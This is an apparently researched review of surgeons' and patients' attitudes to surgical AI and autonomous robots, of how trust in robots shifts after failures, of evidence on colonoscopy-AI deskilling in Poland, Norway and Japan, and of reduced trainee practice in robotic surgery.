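A surgeon's trust in a robot helps patients only if it matches how reliable the robot is in the situation at hand. Suppose one stitch in ten is in inflamed bowel and the rest are in healthy bowel. The robot places 99% of stitches correctly in healthy bowel but only 80% in inflamed bowel, while a surgeon places 95% correctly in both. Out of 1,000 stitches, the surgeon alone would place 50 badly and the robot alone 29. If the surgeon let the robot sew the healthy bowel and sewed the inflamed parts herself, 14 would be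 badly placed. A surgeon who trusted the robot everywhere because of its good average would have about twice as many bad stitches as one who knew where it was weak. Both might say they trust the robot, so a survey that asks only about trust wouldn't reveal this difference.

### What surgeons want from AI during an operation

*Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries on five continents. The surgeons looked at pairs of still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus, one plain and one with an AI overlay, and rated five functions from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

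| Function | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Assistance from a model that handles images and language | 3.94 |
| Guidance on decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the current step of the operation | 3.36 |

The surgeons preferred help with seeing to help with deciding. A wish to stay in control does not fully explain the ratings, because software that recognises the current step of an operation came last even though it makes no decisions. A surgeon who is operating already knows which step she is on. If she were supervising a robot that chose its own next task, she would need to know which step the robot had identified, and might rate step recognition much higher.

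Forty-two of the 53 surgeons (79.2%) had never used AI tools during surgery, yet 40 (75.5%) said they were confident about relying on clinically validated ones. At least 29 gave both answers. This is less surprising because the question specified validated tools, so it asked surgeons to assume the tools had already been shown to work.

Badaloni and colleagues report the surgeons' hopes for AI but not their fears. Forty-six (86.8%) thought AI could improve surgical performance, and 30 ranked safety as the main reason to want it. More thought it would help trainees (90.6%) than consultants (69.8%). Confidence did not differ significantly between novices, intermediates and experts, but each group had only 15 to 21 people, so even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

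American surgeons were more divided. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the robotics committee of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. Of the 55 members who replied, 20 (36.4%) ranked AI navigation or guidance as the new robotic function they most wanted, but 17 (30.9%) ranked it as the one they least wanted.

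The committee members ranked only four functions: navigation, a more flexible ergonomic design, a system to warn of wrong movements or malfunctions, and communication with a remote team. If they had answered at random, about 14 would have put navigation first and about 14 would have put it last. Seventeen put the ergonomic design first and 12 the warning system. Chen and colleagues suggest that the split over AI reflects excitement mixed with anxiety, for instance about data breaches, but the survey had no question about reasons. Some surgeons may have felt that they could navigate without help.

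The seven surgeons interviewed before the survey feared malfunctions that they could not diagnose. One said, "I just reset the robot and cross my fingers." Another had to restart the whole da Vinci system while its instruments were inside the patient. On average, the 55 committee members did not rate malfunctions as significantly more of a problem in robotic surgery than in ordinary keyhole surgery, so surgeons' poor understanding of failures may be a bigger difficulty than how often robots fail. An autonomous robot would make failures harder to understand, because the surgeon would also have to work out whether an unexpected movement was planned or a malfunction.

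### Handing over particular tasks

Surgeons still operate themselves when they use navigation and anatomy labels. No published survey appears to compare surgeons' views on giving camera control, suturing and dissection to an autonomous robot. The closest is *Attitudes of the Surgical Team Toward Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, a 2021 survey of neurosurgical teams by Layard Horsfall, Palmisciano and colleagues. In September 2020, 100 people from 25 countries read six short scenarios. In one, an AI system planned the path of screws in the spine, chose their length and material, and used a robotic arm to insert them autonomously.

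Sixty-six percent agreed with this use of AI, compared with 85% for software that warned the surgeon of hazards. Support was even lower for two uses that involved no physical contact with the patient, with 62% agreeing with a system that interpreted brain scans, booked further scans and suggested next steps such as a transfer to another hospital, and 49% with one that telephoned patients after discharge. Respondents may have thought a machine was better suited to placing screws in bone than to talking to a worried patient.

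Support fell when respondents imagined taking part. Fifty-eight per cent would have felt comfortable on the team during the autonomous screw placement, eight percentage points fewer than agreed with it. The same researchers had earlier found a similar drop among patients and relatives, who were comfortable with partly autonomous surgery in general but less so when they imagined being the patient.

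The spine scenario included no error rate or explanation of how a surgeon could stop the arm, both of which a careful supervisor would want before agreeing. Forty of the 100 respondents were not surgeons, and the published percentages do not separate them from the surgeons. In a preliminary survey, 11 of 33 staff named the reliability of software or data as a disadvantage of AI. Another 11 mentioned loss of surgical skill or the need for extra technical training, and five mentioned overreliance.

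Surgeons' stated wishes about camera control seem to conflict with their reactions in experiments. *Surgeon perception of factors affecting the efficiency of conventional and robotic laparoscopy* reports interviews with 93 keyhole surgeons in India, in which both novices and highly experienced surgeons preferred complete control over the camera. Yet in one experiment in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, users reported the highest confidence when the camera followed their instruments autonomously. In another, less experienced surgeons gave an automatic camera higher usability ratings than more experienced surgeons did.

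The conflict may be smaller than it looks. In ordinary keyhole surgery, a human assistant usually holds the camera, so the Indian surgeons may have wanted control because they were tired of asking someone to move it. A camera that follows the instruments could also spare them from asking. Surgeons who dislike the idea of an autonomous camera may also change their minds once they try one, in which case surveys would be a poor guide to what they will eventually accept.

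Interviews about a gynaecology robot suggest that the choice of which steps to delegate could depend on whether a step can be undone, a criterion the surveys lack. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) described a conceptual miniature robot to seven clinicians and three engineers. The robot would navigate the womb on its own but need a doctor's approval before cutting out a polyp or blocking a fallopian tube. By that criterion, a surgeon could delegate camera movements freely, because she can move the camera back, but would have to approve each cut.

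The participants insisted on supervision by a doctor, but the description they had just heard already included it. The clinicians put safety and ease of use first, while the engineers concentrated on improving the technology and integrating AI. With so few people, this difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to let engineers alone decide which steps need approval.

### What patients expect of the surgeon

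For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Twenty-eight (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot performed some actions without the surgeon's direct control. All 50 expected a surgeon to be in the room. They also expected the surgeon to stay actively involved, oversee decisions and intervene if necessary.

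About 43% of patients were highly willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14% would let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. A robot's movements and decisions can't always be separated. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, controls the clip applier and also decides where the clip should go, and a clip on the main bile duct could do lasting harm. A patient who would let a robot control the instruments but not make such decisions would need one that waits for the surgeon before closing the clip.

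Some patients feared, in line with Bainbridge's argument, that surgeons would depend on the robot and lose the ability to operate without it. One asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Thirty-seven of the 50 wanted to know before consenting how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure, but a hospital could not yet give them a measured takeover time. Others saw the robot as protection against a tired surgeon. One man, whose operation had been fifth or sixth on the day's list, thought a robot would reduce the effects of a long day.

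Patients' answers also depend on what they think a surgical robot does. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, 80 of 116 patients (69%) believed that a robot could perform most or all of an operation. *Teach Me How to Learn* (2023) cites a survey of 264 people in which 55% felt uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery and 88% believed that partly autonomous surgery was already happening. The review calls this belief mistaken, though bone-milling robots were arguably already performing partly autonomous surgery.

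Surveys use "semi-autonomous" to mean different things. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* reports that 1,221 members of the public viewed semi-autonomous robots more favourably than autonomous ones, but the semi-autonomous robot in that survey only gave the surgeon guidance. Wu's patients were judging a robot that acts, so the two results support each other less than they seem to.

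### Who answered, and what they were judging

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badaloni and colleagues | 53 surgeons recruited through one course and its participants' teams | Unknown | Still images |
| Chen and colleagues | 55 members of a robotics committee | 59.8% | A list of four functions |
| Layard Horsfall and colleagues | 100 neurosurgical staff recruited through social media and society emails | Unknown | Written scenarios |
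| Wu and colleagues | 50 patients of one hospital | 9.7% | A spoken description |

All four samples probably lean towards people who are interested in the technology. Chen and colleagues had the best response rate, but 37 committee members did not reply. The share of the whole committee that would rank AI navigation first could therefore be anywhere from 22%, if none of those 37 would have done so, to 62%, if all of them would have. Committee members also know far more about robots than most surgeons do. Nearly two-thirds of those who replied performed more than ten robotic operations a month, whereas only 12 of Badaloni's 53 surgeons usually operated with a robot.

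In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 28 of 50 patients were willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The researchers conclude that most patients would be willing, but their sample is too small to support this. Even if it were random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 69%. The interviewers had also begun by describing several benefits of such robots, which may have made patients more willing.

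Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its overall percentages, because the same people rated every option. Enthusiasts may have raised all the figures in the neurosurgical survey, but they are less likely to have caused the 19-point gap between hazard alerts and autonomous screw placement.

None of these researchers asked people who had supervised an autonomous robot through a series of real operations. Few such people exist outside bone surgery and a handful of other specialties, and most of the 24 surgeons in *Technology-assisted visceral surgery* thought autonomous robots were unlikely to become important in abdominal surgery within five years, though they thought AI could.

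### How trust changes after a success or a failure

Surgeons' answers will probably change once they have watched a robot succeed and fail, but no published experiment appears to have measured this. The nearest evidence from clinicians is the X-ray experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. On a scale from 0 to 5, radiographers' average trust was 3.9 before they saw any AI output, 3.0 while they were using it and 3.2 at the end. Students' trust fell from 4.1 to 3.5 and then 3.4. These averages do not separate the AI's correct answers from its mistakes, and some participants dropped out before the last rating. Wrong feedback still reduced participants' accuracy, even though their trust had fallen.

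*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a laboratory task that measured separately how an automated aid's successes and failures affected trust. In each of 40 trials, participants tried to recognise an image, received a recommendation from the aid, answered again and rated their trust. Failures changed trust more than successes did. A failure also reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right.

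That second result is worrying for supervision. If a surgeon stops a robot from clipping the wrong duct, she may lower her trust in it only slightly because the patient is unharmed, even though the robot's error was just as serious as if the clip had closed. She would have a much better idea of the robot's reliability if she judged it by its near misses as well as the injuries it caused.

A robot's first failure seems to reduce trust the most. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which trust fell less after later failures than after the first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. A surgeon might similarly give up on a useful robot because its one failure in 200 subtasks happened in her first week.

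Trust can also recover too easily after a failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then asked them to predict whether it would succeed. A success raised the robot's perceived reliability by the same amount whether or not it came right after a failure. But one success is very little evidence, since if a robot has failed once in 20 attempts, another success lowers its observed failure rate only from 5% to 4.8%.

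*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) found that when a robot made deliberate errors while bathing people in bed, younger adults' trust fell at first but returned to its starting level while the errors continued. Their trust stayed low when a robot made errors while feeding them. People may get used to mistakes that seem harmless, which is reasonable when a robot misses a patch of skin but not when a surgical robot keeps stitching bowel too shallowly.

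Trust ratings sometimes move in the opposite direction from reliability. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, participants' trust fell after a series of trials without errors and rose after the robot failed. The researchers expected neither change. Trust may also depend on people's own performance. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people who steered a robot along a path trusted it more when it had more autonomy and less when they struggled to follow the path.

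*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, a supervision experiment, found that average trust was even lower after participants chose to interrupt the robot (6.17) than after it failed by itself (6.6). The averages can't show whether participants interrupted because they already distrusted the robot or whether interrupting lowered their trust.

Researchers could study how surgeons supervise a robot by adapting the method of *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, in which clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted or rejected an AI's advice on 21 fictional patients and rated their trust each time. Surgeons could watch a robot sew artificial bowel, with some stitches deliberately made faulty. The researchers would record where the surgeons looked and when they intervened, and ask for a trust rating after every stitch.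 If the robot were much less reliable in inflamed tissue, the researchers could also see whether the surgeons learned to watch it more closely there.

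## Colonoscopy with AI: whether experienced doctors lose skill

Some patients in the Tennessee interviews feared that surgeons who depended on a robot would forget how to operate without one. Researchers have studied a similar question in colonoscopy by measuring how well experienced doctors work without AI after months of using it. In a Polish study, these doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients than before they started using AI. A larger Norwegian trial found no clear decline.

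### How the software marks a growth

The doctor pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while checking the lining for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. A single examination misses about 26% of adenomas, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). The doctor misses some because they lie behind a fold, out of the camera's view, and others because she doesn't recognise them on the screen.

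Detection software helps doctors notice growths that appear on the screen. A neural network analyses the camera images for the shapes and structures of polyps and marks anything suspicious with a green box in real time. The doctor decides whether the box contains a real growth and whether to remove it. A summary of 28 randomised trials in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20%, mainly because doctors found more very small growths.

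The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor, since older people and men have more adenomas. A falling rate can therefore mean that the doctors got worse or that the patients had fewer adenomas.

### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The main comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the software arrived and 648 from roughly the three months after. The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the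 software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

Nineteen doctors performed these 1,443 colonoscopies. Each had already done more than 2,000, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). This is equivalent to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%, so the adjustment did not reduce the decline.

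Among 1,000 similar patients, a six-percentage-point fall means that doctors find an adenoma in 224 people instead of 284. If the doctors' performance is the reason, 60 people go home wrongly believing that they have no adenomas. The confidence interval for that number is 16 to 105.

Far fewer than 60 of them would develop cancer. Zhang and colleagues report that each one-point rise in the detection rate goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer after colonoscopy, and that such cancers occur in about one patient per 1,000 each year. If the relationship also held for falls in the detection rate, a six-point fall would raise the risk by about 20%, or roughly two extra cancers per 1,000 patients over ten years. This estimate is probably too high, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the software arrived (0.063) as before (0.062), so any growths they missed were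 probably the less dangerous ones.

### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

After the software arrived, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Younger patients would be expected to have fewer adenomas and men to have more, so the two changes would have opposite effects. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so 61-year-olds and 75-year-olds would have counted as the same.

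The reasons for the examination also shifted. The researchers had no recorded reason for 35% of patients before and 40% after, and their adjustment for reasons only separated alarm symptoms from everything else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers remaining differences between the patients a major concern.

Workload changed even more, with the centres contributing 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without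 AI. Patients from a waiting list may also differ from those seen sooner. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

The increase in workload may be partly an artefact, though. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, a surprisingly even split for a study meant to include every eligible patient. If each centre stopped at about 200, the figures would exaggerate the increase, and it would be unclear how the centres chose those patients.

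Season is harder to rule out, because the earlier period ran from September to late November or mid-December and the later one ran until March. Sánchez lists season and longer-term trends among the alternative explanations. Researchers could have tested these explanations with data from the same months a year earlier or from similar centres without AI, but the study included neither.

The date determined whether the software was on, so doctors had little opportunity to reserve it for difficult patients, which is a strength of the design. But the date only separated AI from non-AI examinations after the software was introduced. It did not make the autumn patients comparable with the winter ones, and Zhou found it unclear whether all the later non-AI patients had been part of the random assignment.

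The results from the AI days are the best reason to suspect that the patients changed. With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, still below the 28.4% they found without it in the autumn. If the software helped as much as it did in randomised trials, the winter patients probably had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, and that the same effect may have exaggerated AI's benefit in those trials. These data can't show which explanation is right, because the winter difference between AI and non-AI days was only about three percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 7.5.

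Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before AI was introduced and 1.92 afterwards. If doctors had begun to overlook more adenomas, this average should have fallen, because some of these patients have several. The result fits a change in patients slightly better than a loss of skill, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate decline.

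### Where the decline was largest

Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Without AI, after it arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since a centre that happened to have an unusually good autumn would likely have a more ordinary winter. That would help explain why the rate fell more at Centre 3 than at Centre 4, but not why the average of all four centres fell.

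Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. About two-thirds of the overall decline therefore came from five doctors. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and a few individuals with high starting rates could have produced the whole difference between the women and the men. Generalising to experienced doctors as a group is therefore risky, because the study included far fewer doctors than colonoscopies.

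### Lost skill or a new habit

Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which the Polish researchers cite, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor used to the software's green boxes might search less actively on days without them, while still recognising adenomas as well as ever.

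van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That would be a sensible trade while the software is working. The Polish study did not measure how much of the bowel the doctors exposed, so it provides no evidence that they made this trade.

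If the doctors had only picked up a habit, it might disappear within days of switching the software off for good, but a lost skill would need retraining. The Polish doctors never stopped using AI during the study, so it could not show how quickly they would have recovered.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did remove the software. From November 2021 to June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 in each phase. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

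At the start, six doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp that she judged to be 5 mm or larger. This is quicker to measure than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
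|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced doctors did not benefit. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, with odds ratios of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced.

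The trial gives no good evidence that the software taught the less experienced doctors anything lasting. Their combined detection rate in the last phase was still up by more than half of the earlier gain, but the mix of doctors had changed. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase, and two of those three had some of the lowest detection rates. If every doctor had performed the same share of the colonoscopies as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below their starting rate.

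The result for the experienced doctors is reassuring but does not rule out a meaningful loss of skill. Their rate started at 28.3%, and the confidence interval is consistent with a final rate between about 23% and 31%. Three of the six did better after the software was removed and three did worse. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary improvement over the months could have hidden a small decline.

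### Why Norway does not simply overturn Poland

The Norwegian trial does not support the Polish finding, but the two studies measured doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and non-AI days when they were measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. An average over the whole last phase could miss a dip in the first few weeks, so it would be worth checking the same data for one.

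The two teams also counted different growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found stayed the same, so any extra misses were probably among smaller growths. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in detection confined to that size.

A third difference is how much the doctors relied on the software. It did not help the experienced Norwegians even while it was running, and the researchers suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Doctors who pay little attention to the software's boxes have little reason to stop searching for themselves. The trial may therefore show that experienced doctors keep their skills when they don't rely on the software, without showing that they can rely on it safely.

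Even without these differences, the results don't clearly contradict each other. If AI had the same effect on experienced doctors in both countries, odds ratios at least this different would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

### Three years of alternating in Japan

The conditions in a Japanese study were closer to those in the Polish one, because its doctors also kept working both with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, where half of the examination rooms had the AI software. They matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

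The doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept improving at detection without AI, and the others stayed about the same. This is the most direct evidence against the interpretation of the Polish results. However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

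The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but warns that the team included developers of the software. It also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 Polish doctors were experienced.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and the difference for cancers was more than twofold. But a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a 3 mm polyp, and the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so that difference may have more to do with which patients went to which room.

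*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. The colonoscopy studies justify taking that worry seriously, but they are weak evidence that doctors have already lost skill, since one found a decline and two did not. In their reply to published letters, the Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

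### When the help outweighs the loss

Even if the Polish decline was real, AI could still benefit patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose doctors' detection rate is 8.1 points above its original level when they use AI and 6 points below it when they don't. A hospital's overall detection rate would then rise if it used AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. If the 8.1 points are instead added to the lowered rate, doctors using AI would be only 2.1 points above the original rate, and the hospital would need to use AI in more than about 74% of colonoscopies.

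Hospitals don't always get the benefit seen in trials. Zhou's unit at Stanford found no significant improvement in a three-month test and stopped using the software. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that a much larger study of US veterans' hospitals, with over 334,000 colonoscopies, found that AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Neither result shows how those doctors perform when the software fails.

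### Doctors who trained with AI

Orzeszko and colleagues studied six doctors at the start of their careers, three trained with detection software and three without it. The researchers compared each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI. Those trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile growths, which lie flat against the lining and are easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

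The software may have taught them what subtle growths look like, or made them more thorough. They spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

This study is weaker than its 6,000 patients make it look, because the training differed between doctors and there were only six of them. Colonoscopists' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% among trainees in research the paper cites. If doctors' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two groups of three would differ by at least as much as these did about one time in five, even if the training had no effect. The study was also retrospective, and nobody assigned the trainees to groups at random.

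Still, it is a reason not to assume that assistance always weakens learning, at least when trainees do the work themselves, as they also did with the drill stop.

### What carries over to a surgeon's eyes

The closest surgical equivalent is software that labels ducts and arteries while the surgeon operates. If she gets used to the labels, she might search the anatomy less carefully without them, as the Polish doctors may have done in the bowel. In a hospital that has the software in only some of its operating rooms, surgeons would alternate between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did when the decline appeared.

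A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot uses her eyes differently from a doctor doing a colonoscopy with AI. She still has to look for errors, so she gets some practice at visual search, but mostly for faults in the robot's work. She gets less practice at deciding where to cut or when the anatomy is too unclear to continue. A surgeon who agrees with hundreds of the gallbladder robot's choices may remain good at recognising a sensible plan but become slower at making one. None of the colonoscopy studies tested this kind of judgement.

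A common proposal is for doctors to practise regularly with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with separate records of how doctors perform with and without the software. But the Polish doctors worked without AI in almost half of their later colonoscopies, which is far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If AI caused their decline, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. They might have needed feedback on what they had missed, which routine colonoscopy rarely provides.

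### Hand skills

Colonoscopy with AI is a poor guide to whether doctors lose hand skills, because the doctor always steers the camera herself. The Polish doctors failed to reach the far end of the bowel in 4 of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 8 of 648 afterwards, too few failures to interpret.

Aviation is a better comparison for surgery because manual flying, like tying a knot in fragile bowel, depends on finely judged movements. The Polish researchers' reply cites research linking heavy automation to weaker manual flying among pilots. Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose manual skill in much the same way.

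The less often a robot needs help, the more practice its supervising surgeon would lose. Suppose she now places 3,000 stitches a year by hand. With a robot that needed correcting as often as STAR did on artificial bowel, she would correct about 500. Many of those corrections would be small adjustments through a computer, which exercise her judgement more than her hands. With a robot that needed correcting once in 1,000 stitches, she would correct three a year, which is in effect a permanent break from practising sewing.

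How surgeons perform after long breaks for parental leave, illness or research is a natural starting point for estimating this loss. Leave is a more complete break than supervision, because a supervisor still sees tissue every day and may do other parts of the operation herself. But returning from leave can be easier, because a surgeon can start with simple operations and an experienced colleague beside her. A supervisor would have to resume in the middle of an operation, on the stitch that the robot could not manage.

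Hospitals could measure any loss of skill before it harms anyone. They could time and grade each surgeon's hand-sewn joins on artificial bowel before a robot arrives, then repeat the test every few months. They could also randomly assign some surgeons to supervise the robot in most of their operations and others to keep sewing by hand. A difference between the two groups would be much easier to interpret than the change between autumn and winter in the Polish colonoscopy study.

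## Trainees at the robotic console

A surgeon who trains alongside an autonomous robot may never learn to sew a join by hand. Teleoperated robots have already caused a milder version of this problem. A person still controls every movement, but the introduction of these robots changed who gets to practise.

### Four hands at the table, two at the console

Most open operations need two people working in the wound at once, so the senior surgeon has a practical reason to involve a trainee. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes Kristen, a resident (a doctor in specialist training), helping with an open prostate operation. She and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient, and she leads while he guides her. By the end he has stepped back, and Kristen lets a junior resident sew the last stitches.

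Six months later, Kristen attends a robotic version of the operation. The senior surgeon sits at the console, holds the tissue with one instrument, cuts with another, and can do nearly everything himself. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours, about 6% of the time. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

The senior surgeon in both operations knows that Kristen needs practice. But with a single console, he can let her practice only by giving his seat to someone slower and more likely to make mistakes. Trainees mostly watched on a screen instead. In an article on Robohub, Beane quotes a chief of urology who compared this to trying to become an actor by watching movies.

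Green, Mahuron and colleagues interviewed 24 robotic surgeons, who had mastered the operations before learning to use the robot. The residents they taught also had the harder task of learning both at once.

### Beane's field study

For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five American hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. He watched 94 operations totalling 478 hours, according to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), which reprints much of an article by Beane.

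Trainees learned open surgery by doing a little more each time, but this method failed for most of them in robotic surgery. Beane wrote on Robohub that residents at his sites generally had ten to twenty times less operating time with the robot. According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, he later gave Wired his own estimate that at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding.

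The minority who became competent did so by unofficial means, which Beane called shadow learning. Some specialised in robotics early, often in medical school, and neglected the rest of their training. Others rehearsed alone. One resident watched an hour-long video of the same procedure about 200 times, and some trainees stayed into the evening to use the simulator, because its software often ran only on the real console, which was in use all day.

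Other trainees found places where they could operate with little supervision, sometimes against hospital policy. Urology residents from leading hospitals rotated to departments where the senior surgeons had less experience with robots. Those surgeons trusted the visitors' training, were less able to spot flaws in their work, and sometimes asked them for advice. The residents learned a great deal from struggling near the limit of their ability, but their patients had less protection than hospital policy was meant to provide.

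Shadow learning also helped some trainees at the expense of others. Beane explains in The Conversation that senior surgeons gave more console time to residents who already operated well, so those who started behind fell further back. But Beane thought the early specialists would be poorly prepared to convert to open surgery in an emergency, because they had neglected it.

Beane's study convincingly explains why trainees got fewer chances to practise, but it is weaker evidence of how skilled they became. At the 13 hospitals where interviews took place, senior surgeons judged which trainees were high-performing, and a surgeon may rate a resident highly partly because he has seen her operate more. Robotic surgery was also newer then, so fewer teachers had mastered the robot, and many residency programmes have since added formal robotic training.

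### How much trainees operate now

Recent figures vary widely between hospitals and operations. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026) used data the robot recorded during 59 lung operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023. Every operation had two consoles, one for the senior surgeon and one for the trainee. Before using the console, trainees had to assist at the bedside in ten cases and pass a 13-module simulator course.

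Senior trainees, in their sixth or seventh year, accounted for 23% of the time the instruments were in use and 15% of the distance the instruments travelled. Junior trainees accounted for 2% of the time and almost none of the distance. A senior trainee controlled the instruments for more than half of the active time in only 6 of 42 operations. These figures may overstate the trainees' share of the work, because slow or wandering movements add more time and distance than an expert's would for the same work. However, four of the eight senior trainees were visitors to the thoracic unit from emergency surgery training, so surgeons may have trusted them with less.

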